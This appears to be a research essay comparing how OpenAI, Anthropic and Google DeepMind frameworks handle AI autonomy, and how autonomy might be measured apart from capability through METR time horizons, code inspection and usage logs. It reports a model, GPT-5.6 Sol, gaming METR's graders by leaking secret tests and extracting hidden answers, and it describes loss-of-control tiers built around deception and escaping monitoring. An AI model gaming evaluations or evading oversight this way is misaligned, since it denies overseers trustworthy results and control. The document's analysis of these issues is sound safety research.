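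OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is somewhat inconsistent about when it requires safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, welcomes the clearer structure but doubts that the framework commits the company to much. It also objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's table of thresholds supports this complaint, since only the cybersecurity row mentions them. Elsewhere in the document, however, the company asks for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category. Under either rule, a highly autonomous agent below High in all three categories would need no such report.

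### A second OpenAI framework, written for regulators

Laws brought autonomy back into OpenAI's published thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complied with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a category for loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The category also includes the serious crimes listed in California's law, if a model commits them autonomously.

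The category has three tiers. At Tier 1, the model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At Tier 2, it is roughly as useful as a human expert on complex, sustained work, and it can evade detection in a variety of tests. At Tier 3, it is better than the best experts at most complex projects, operates autonomously for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

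To reach a higher tier, a model must become more skilled and better at deception, and at the top it must also become more general and more independent. The tiers are a poor fit for a system that is strong in only one of these ways. A network-management agent that ran alone for months and hid its mistakes from its operators would not reach Tier 3, because it wouldn't beat experts at "most complex projects". OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except for self-improvement, so it may well separate these traits later.

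The two OpenAI documents also cover different models. The Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. This includes agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier, and old models whose conditions of use have changed significantly. This test doesn't require generality, so a specialised hacking program could qualify. The Frontier Governance Framework covers only models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU, which start from generality and compute.

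The Frontier Governance Framework sets its harm threshold close to California's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's. Suppose OpenAI built a narrow trading agent that could lose $5 billion of other people's money in an afternoon. Neither framework would cover it, because the loss would be too small for the Preparedness Framework and the agent would be too narrow for the Frontier Governance Framework.

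### The rewrite of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This followed a containment failure, the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promises a new edition that joins up monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and better reflects the environments in which models operate. Axios noted in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the existing document dated back to 2023.

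The new edition does not appear to be out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes a framework for safety documentation during training as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the three tracked categories and the High and Critical levels from April 2025.

OpenAI has already changed how it handles models before release. It now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The requirement depends on both capability and access to tools, so the same model needs less monitoring when it has no tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, similarly sets separate controls for research, use by staff and release to the public. Both policies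 are closer to the deployment view than anything in the 2025 thresholds, although OpenAI still decides which models are dangerous by testing what they can do.

Astra shows that a domain threshold can capture much of what an autonomy threshold would measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". If OpenAI had set a separate autonomy threshold, Astra might have crossed it too, but the company would have learned little beyond what it already knew from the cybersecurity result.

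### Anthropic's move from autonomy to speed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards on models that showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". In October 2024, the company made autonomy a checkpoint that prompted further testing but did not automatically trigger stricter safeguards. By then, its evaluators were using software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Measuring tasks by expert time is related to METR's time horizon.

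Automated AI research gradually became the main concern. Anthropic's version log (2026) shows that the company split an existing research threshold into two in March 2025. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, which tests independent action, though within one occupation. The higher one was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate at which AI systems scale up, which needn't involve independent action.

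Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.0, the threshold was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This measures speed, so a model could meet it by helping thousands of supervised researchers, and working entirely alone would not be enough if the model saved nobody any time. In principle, the model wouldn't need broad abilities either, since one that could only design training algorithms would meet the threshold if its algorithms were good enough.

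Some readers took the wording to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. In April 2026, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities overall, which is a harder test if research also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up. As a simple model, let $s$ be the share of a project's time that depends on researchers' own work, with the rest spent waiting for experiments to run, and let $p$ be the factor by which AI raises their productivity. The whole project then speeds up by

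$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/p}$$

If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, doubling their productivity the rest of the time makes progress only a third faster. Even infinite productivity would only double the pace, which is just enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. In practice, researchers might find ways to run fewer or cheaper experiments, so progress could exceed this limit.

OpenAI also measures speed, but its threshold is higher. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires that a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace last for several months. A threefold acceleration would be well above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's, though the companies use different baseline years. OpenAI calls its speed measure a lagging indicator, since the acceleration must already have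 happened, and pairs it with a leading indicator, the arrival of a superhuman research agent.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold of its old policy, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. That was a sensible response to a doubtful measurement. It gave the public an analysis of what the model might do on its own initiative, without Anthropic having to settle whether the model had reached the threshold.

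### Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the comparison

Google DeepMind made similar changes. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented computers. The company dropped this threshold in the February 2025 edition. The September 2025 edition has one AI research threshold for a substantial acceleration of progress, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. It also has exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation, and can get around oversight, well enough to undermine human control.

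| Framework | Models covered | Where autonomy appears | Sense of autonomy | Could a narrow model trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold | Inside some thresholds, and as two research categories | Autonomous capability | Yes, if its one skill is on the list, such as hacking |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Models covered by the Californian and EU laws | In the loss-of-control tiers | Autonomous capability | No, because those laws require generality |
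| Anthropic, AI research threshold (version 3.1, 2026) | Anthropic's own models | Not required, because the threshold measures speed | None | In principle, if it doubled the rate of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Its frontier models | In the research-automation threshold | Autonomous capability | Unlikely, because frontier models are general |

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, comes closest to being an exception. Its 2025 risk assessment rates a model's autonomy separately from its capability and use case. This at least lets an assessor record that a narrow system acts on its own. Whether that changes what anyone has to do depends on how the ratings combine, as it did for the Future of Life Institute's tiers.

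None of the thresholds in the table depends on permitted autonomy. If a customer switches off approvals on a model that has already passed OpenAI's tests, the model's category ratings don't change. OpenAI can reopen its assessment when it makes a significant change to a model's conditions of use, but a setting it already offers customers probably wouldn't count as one.

### Harms that nobody listed

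Critics can object that a list of dangerous capabilities protects people only from the harms its writers thought of. An agent with control over payments, medical records or factory equipment might do great damage by mistake, even without skill in hacking or chemistry. Supporters of general thresholds start with the breadth of a system's abilities for much the same reason.

OpenAI's changes to its own list give the objection some force. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its tracked categories, saying that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies were up to society at large. Thirteen months later, the *Frontier Governance Framework* included "harmful manipulation" among its four systemic risks. OpenAI called its approach exploratory and still thought monitoring after release would do more good than testing beforehand, so its legal position had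 changed more than its view of the risk.

The companies argue for demoting autonomy on the grounds that a threshold must cover something severe and measurable, or it will trigger expensive safeguards for no clear reason. This seems right about OpenAI's old "Model autonomy" category. Its levels mixed freelance tasks with machine-learning research, and a company whose model reached Medium would not have known whether to tighten its network security or watch for misuse. Making self-improvement a separate category gave OpenAI a clearer danger to prepare for.

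However, measurability is a weaker reason than it seems. Self-improvement stayed on the list even though one of its two Critical indicators can be applied only after the fact, and Anthropic has struggled to rule out that its models have crossed its own research threshold. Testing whether an agent can run unattended for a day and stop when told to seems fairly tractable by comparison. But such a test has no direct link to a severe harm, so the obstacle is more likely severity than measurement.

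The "net new" criterion may exclude more risks than any other. Trading programs could already lose enormous sums in 2021, and automatic controllers could already damage machinery. A new agent that did the same things at the same scale would fail the criterion however little supervision it had. The exclusion is defensible because a framework for new dangers from frontier AI needn't also regulate old ones, and OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with many harms below the severe level. But a regulator who copied the list as a complete account of AI risk would also copy this exclusion, probably without noticing.

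These thresholds can also miss slow damage. An unsupervised agent might wrongly refuse one disability claim in fifty, across a whole country, for a year before anybody checked. The lack of supervision would let the errors build up, but people would not feel the full harm at once and the government could eventually repay most of them, so the case would probably fail the last of OpenAI's criteria.

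The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's list included hacking, the relevant ability. But the incident happened in a test environment, where the 2025 framework required fewer safeguards than for release unless a model was at Critical. OpenAI's remedy was to isolate its research computers, monitor its models more closely and limit what the models could reach. Those measures would also help against an agent that did damage in a way nobody had listed.

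A company could keep its list of dangerous capabilities and add a checkpoint like Anthropic's from 2024. A model that could work unsupervised for long periods would then get extra tests and a review of what it could access, even if it had crossed no domain threshold. This would be far less burdensome than treating autonomy as a severe risk in itself, and it would require someone to look for dangers outside the list. The checkpoint would still miss most narrow systems, because most firms that build trading bots and warehouse robots have no frontier safety framework to add it to.

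## Can autonomy be measured apart from capability?

A company can use a checkpoint for unsupervised work only if it can tell when a model has reached it. Evaluators can test what an agent does alone, inspect what its owner lets it do, or study logs of what it has done in use. Testing is the most developed method, but it measures independence and skill together. Permissions and usage logs are easier to separate from skill, although they give much cruder measurements.

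### How METR measures a time horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first times people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

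An agent then attempts each task six times, with nobody to help it. There are well over a hundred tasks, and software can grade the results automatically. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and then fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. We can write the curve as

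$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $t$ is the time a human needs, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

For example, take an invented agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than its horizon, so its chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{1.2})$, or about 23%. To find its 80% horizon, we set $p = 0.8$, which gives

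$$0.6\,(\log_2 60 - \log_2 t) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The task has to be about 12 minutes long, which is about 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. By the same arithmetic, the agent's 99% horizon is 18 seconds. Someone who plans to leave an agent alone with a bank account would care most about the 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

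A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner can't use the horizon to predict which group a new job belongs to.

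METR warns that a time horizon is not how long an agent can run by itself, since agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. METR varies the difficulty of the tasks but never gives the agent human help, so a model can get a longer horizon simply by becoming a better programmer.

Suppose two models each have a horizon of one hour when they work alone. If a person answers their questions, the first model's horizon rises to eight hours and the second's to 70 minutes. The first model gains far more from human help, but METR's test would give both the same score.

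### Current horizons and their error ranges

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. In June, METR (2026) published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

| Model and scoring rule | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
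|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | Far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a regulator had set a 24-hour threshold, Sol would have been below it under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two.

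Under METR's standard rule, a model that ignores the limits of its task and looks for the answer key gets a lower time-horizon score. This makes the time horizon an odd threshold for autonomy, because such a model is acting on its own in a worrying way. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work, but a regulator worried about unsupervised systems would also want to know the cheating rate.

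The figures have since grown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

METR has struggled to write tasks fast enough to keep up with the models it tests. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task set, raising the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated". When a model solves almost every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, which is partly why the interval for Opus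 4.6 is so wide. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this set was unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A long time horizon on tasks that a computer can grade is therefore weak evidence that a model can work alone on tasks that need judgement.

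Horizon estimates also depend on other choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

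*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, included the uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This instability is a problem for regulators, who have to decide whether a particular model is above or below a threshold, though not for forecasters, who mostly need the trend.

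### Reading permissions from an agent's code

An evaluator can sometimes measure an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose scoring the orchestration code, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when it acts. Their taxonomy covers two attributes, impact and oversight, and they demonstrate it on AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and on some applications. According to a fuller version of the paper, inspecting code avoids much of the cost of running an agent on test tasks, and the risk that it does damage during testing.

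An oversight score separates autonomy from capability. Suppose one line of an agent's code requires a person to confirm each command before it runs. If the developer deletes that line, the oversight score should change, even though the model is the same and would get the same results on any benchmark of what it can do alone. If the developer keeps the line and installs a stronger model, the oversight score should stay the same.

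The impact score, by contrast, depends on what the agent can affect. A regulator who merged impact and oversight into a single level would again confuse autonomy with the power to act.

Code inspection also shows only part of what an agent is permitted to do. An agent may decide for itself when to ask for help, and that behaviour comes from its training and instructions as much as from the orchestration code. An approval step in the code doesn't show that anyone reads the requests. Anthropic says it has limited visibility into the agents its customers build, so an outside evaluator would probably need legal powers or the developer's cooperation to get the code.

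Levels based on the user's role, like those used in Staufer and colleagues' AI Agent Index, are practical for comparing commercial agents whose code is private. But when a product offers several settings, a rater has to choose whether to rate its default setting, its most independent setting or the way most customers use it, and these can belong at different levels.

### The least help an agent needs

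Feng and colleagues argue that if autonomy is a design decision, evaluators should measure it separately from capability. They propose tests in which a user works with the agent on the task, and one use for such tests is to find the least user involvement with which the agent still does the job well enough. If $S(u)$ is the agent's success rate with an amount of user involvement $u$, and $S^*$ is the success rate the evaluator requires, the result is

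$$u_{\min} = \min\{u : S(u) \ge S^*\}$$

Suppose the evaluator requires an 80% success rate. A hypothetical agent succeeds on 55% of tasks alone, 75% if a person answers its questions, and 85% if a person also reviews its plan. The least human involvement that meets the requirement is answering the agent's questions and reviewing its plan.

This is more informative than a benchmark score because it would distinguish the two models that gained so differently from human help and show what sort of help each one needed. But it still mostly measures autonomous capability. A better model would usually need less help, so $u_{\min}$ would fall even if nobody changed any permissions.

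The test would be more useful to a regulator who also checked the agent's permissions, because neither the success rate nor the permission setting alone would reveal a mismatch between the supervision the agent needs and the supervision it gets. If the invented agent needs a person to review its plan, but its owner has set it to run without review, it has too little supervision for the job. If the owner requires approval of every step, the owner could require fewer approvals.

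### What usage logs show

Anthropic's study of agent use drew on two kinds of data. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product, and people use it mainly for programming. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from the API other companies use to build on its models. Those calls came from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions.

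Claude Code's longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the user base doubled between January and mid-February and partly because people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays, neither of which involves a change in the model.

Run length is also an awkward measure because it depends on how fast a model generates text. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 40-minute run consisted only of generating text, the fast mode would cut it to 16 minutes, though the model would take the same actions with the same lack of supervision. A company could therefore get under a threshold set in minutes by buying faster chips.

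How users approve actions is closer to what a regulator would want to know. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

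That seems plausible, but other explanations also fit. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may only reflect people finding the setting that changes this. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. In either case, the share of actions that a person approves is a poor measure of supervision by itself. Anthropic advises regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, and not to require approval of every action.

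Claude Code also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of stops it offered a choice of approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. Permissions alone would not predict this behaviour, since the agent could have kept going in at least some of these cases.

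Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Autonomy appears to have risen with capability, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether people intervened less because the agent had improved, because they had learned to give better instructions, or because they had stopped checking.

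Anthropic had Claude rate the tool calls for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Ratings like these can put independent action and possible harm on separate scales. But Anthropic says the scores are more useful for comparing actions than on their own, and it gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number, so a legal threshold at 7 would have no definite meaning.

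The logs have large gaps. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades happened, and believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests. A customer may have a person check an agent's work after it leaves Anthropic's system, which would make the agent look more autonomous than it is. The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many tool calls and excludes agents that run on other companies' models. Even in Claude Code, users who turn on automatic approval leave much the same record whether they watch without interrupting or walk away.

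### Data from other companies

Related figures from other AI companies mostly describe how much work agents get done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and people still decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system. It is a good example of high capability with limited authority, but the announcement doesn't measure how closely people supervise each session.

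OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), are closer to a real-world time horizon. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These rates come from real work, so they avoid some of the artificiality of METR's tests. But they are still success rates, which a better model would raise even if nobody gave it more freedom.

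*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such data contradict the long horizons in AI forecasts. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as the horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam derived these estimates from general capability scores, not from METR tests of the same models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. METR would also expect some gap, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its contractors are more like new hires than staff who know the project. But even a gap a third as large would matter for a threshold, because an agent that seemed able to work alone for a week might need help within a few hours in a real office.

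A follow-up by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The extended period helps with tracking trends over time, but the data still come from the same product.

### Would two raters choose the same level?

A level that triggers legal duties has to mean the same thing to different assessors. Zheng and colleagues made this a design principle at ExxonMobil, so that different reviewers, teams and organisations would reach consistent conclusions about similar systems. They give examples to help reviewers. A market forecast that comes only from a statistical time-series model is at C1, the lowest capability level, while an agent that also analyses market sentiment and reasons about the result is more advanced. But they admit that the line between perception and low-level reasoning is often blurred. Clear wording should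 improve agreement between reviewers, but measuring the improvement would require a trial.

Claude Code would be hard to place on Feng and colleagues' levels, because careful raters could use the definitions to justify Level 2, 3 or 4. In its default setting, the user approves every action, which suggests the approver role at Level 4. But Feng and colleagues also say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. When Claude Code offers a choice of approaches, the user acts more like a consultant, at Level 3. And 7% of interruptions happen because users want to take the next step themselves, as a collaborator would at Level 2.

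Anthropic's study partially checked one rater, Claude, by having staff compare some of its labels with their own reading of the records. Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes detected a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement, such as the 73% of tool calls that appeared to have a person in the loop, as upper bounds. An automated inspector with the same bias would classify some unsupervised agents as supervised. The check concerned a simple yes-or-no question, so it doesn't show whether people, or another company's model, would also give a trading agent 7.7 out of 10.

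Statisticians usually measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two inspectors assigned the same level to 60 of 100 deployments, and chance alone would produce 25 matches, kappa would be $(0.60 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25)$, or about 0.47. That is well above chance, but the inspectors would still disagree on 40 deployments, so a company given an expensive classification would have good reason to ask for a second opinion. For ordered levels, weighted kappa can count a disagreement between Levels 2 and 5 more heavily than one between Levels 3 and 4.

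### What would separate autonomy from capability

Much agent evaluation still measures skill. Lassiter and Bent, whose survey treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of an AI agent, discuss the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which standardises testing across nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation and customer service. They object that these benchmarks measure only specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, and not the components of the five dimensions. But they define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and if autonomy is a capacity, any test of it will also partly test how good the agent is.

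Changing the model or the permissions would affect each measure differently. The table shows the effects we should expect if everything else stays the same.

| Measure | Sense of autonomy | A stronger model replaces the old one | The owner switches off approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Autonomous capability | Rises | No change |
| Least involvement needed | Autonomous capability | Less involvement needed | No change |
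| Oversight score from code | Permitted autonomy | No change | Changes to show less oversight |
| Share of sessions with automatic approval | Permitted autonomy, as users choose it | No immediate change, but trust may grow | Rises |
| Length of uninterrupted runs | Observed autonomy | Could rise or fall | Probably rises |
| Claude's rating from 1 to 10 | Observed autonomy | Uncertain | Probably rises |

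Permitted autonomy can be measured apart from capability, at least in principle, because someone can change either one without changing the other. Observed autonomy is harder to isolate, because an agent's capability affects how much people trust it and how quickly it finishes. Autonomous capability can't be fully separated from capability, because it is a kind of capability. Evaluators can still distinguish it from skill with human help by testing the same agent with and without that help.

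The expectations in the table need to be tested in an experiment. An evaluator could take two models, one clearly stronger than the other, and give them the same tools and tasks. Each model would do the tasks under each of four rules: a person approves every action, approves only irreversible actions, reviews the work at fixed checkpoints, or has no role until the end. Independent raters would then score the autonomy of each deployment from its code, settings and logs, without seeing the model's name or benchmark results.

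If the raters mostly agreed, and their scores changed with the rules but hardly at all with the model, this would be strong evidence that autonomy can support its own threshold. If the stronger model got higher scores under the same rule, the raters would probably be rewarding skill, or the model would be using its freedom differently. Researchers could use the logs to help tell these apart, for instance by checking whether the stronger model asked fewer questions. If the raters couldn't agree even with the written rules in front of them, a legal threshold based on their levels would be premature.

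As in the audit of doctors who rarely override a diagnostic system, the evaluator should also plant known errors, such as a command to delete the wrong database. Otherwise a deployment in which people click "yes" to everything would count as closely supervised.

This would take more work than an ordinary benchmark but not an unreasonable amount. METR needs about 1,000 runs, and at least one to two weeks, to measure a model's time horizon. At that scale, testing two models under four rules would take 8,000 runs, and a person would have to be available to supervise under three of those rules. Using 50 tasks with three attempts each would reduce the total to 1,200 runs.

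## Do autonomy and generality vary independently in real systems?

Testing autonomy separately is only worth the expense if the results differ from what a generality score would have predicted. Suppose a system's autonomy $a$ always rose with its generality $g$, so that $a = f(g)$ for some increasing function $f$. Then

$$a \ge a^* \iff g \ge f^{-1}(a^*)$$

and a regulator could replace any threshold on autonomy with a threshold on generality that caught exactly the same systems. If the two properties come apart, the replacement makes mistakes. With a loose relationship, it misjudges systems near the line. If some systems are very autonomous and very narrow, it misses them completely.

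Researchers have a lot of data on how autonomy and generality relate in language models, but very little for other kinds of system. In language models, autonomous capability rises fairly closely with general capability. This supports using a single threshold, but the evidence covers only one sense of autonomy and one kind of system.

### Turning generality into a number

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to decide whether a model has the "significant generality" that the AI Act requires. Two of the researchers also wrote the 2020 paper that measured generality by the steepness of a curve, a measure that didn't capture breadth. The 2025 study starts from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and tests four: attention and search; comprehension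 and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

Each test question gets a separate demand level for each ability, since a question may require difficult logic but little searching. Language models assign the levels using written rubrics, and the existing set covers more than 16,000 questions. To score a model on logic, an evaluator plots its success rate against the logical demand of the questions. At each level, the evaluator leaves out questions that demand more of some other ability, so a model doesn't lose marks for logic because it misread a long text. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

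Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in $10^l$ could answer a question at level $l$. Checking level 1 or 2 takes a few dozen people per question, but checking level 5 directly would take about 100,000. They suggest testing people on the easier questions and extrapolating to the harder ones, which makes the top of the scale rather speculative.

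The last step combines the scores, either by averaging them or by counting how many abilities reach a cut-off. Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 language models, using the existing scale. Six of them show the pattern:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Highest cut-off passed (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
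| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | None |

Eight of the 15 models count as general with a cut-off of 3.5, four with 4.0 and only o1 with 4.5. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 matches what people intuitively call general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, although its mean of 3.90 falls just short. They also suggest requiring a pass in three of the four abilities, because even the best models have occasional blind spots.

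By contrast, the choice of average makes no difference at these three cut-offs. A weak score lowers the harmonic mean more than the arithmetic mean, but the models have few weak scores. A hypothetical system with scores of 7, 2, 2 and 2 would have an arithmetic mean of 3.25 and a harmonic mean of 2.43, so it would exceed a cut-off of 3 only under the arithmetic mean. The choice of average may therefore matter for purpose-built systems.

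In the two model families the study plotted, scores rose with parameter count and training compute, though more slowly at the largest sizes. Size predicted scores less well across families. The table's 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passes at 4.0, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama model fails.

Planning and acting are on the longer list of 14 abilities but not among the four, so a model doesn't score as general simply because it is a good agent. This helps when comparing generality with autonomy. However, the procedure excludes any system that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, so a chess engine gets no score, but the comparison requires a low score.

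### How much one factor explains

Most of the evidence on whether general skill and agent skill go together comes from ordinary benchmark scores. Researchers take a table of models and benchmarks and look for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This is the first principal component. If $k$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, its share of the variance is

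$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is about 81%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, it would be 1/12, or about 8%.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first principal component captured about half the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the rest. The second component had positive weights for agent tasks, such as office work in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights for video understanding, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

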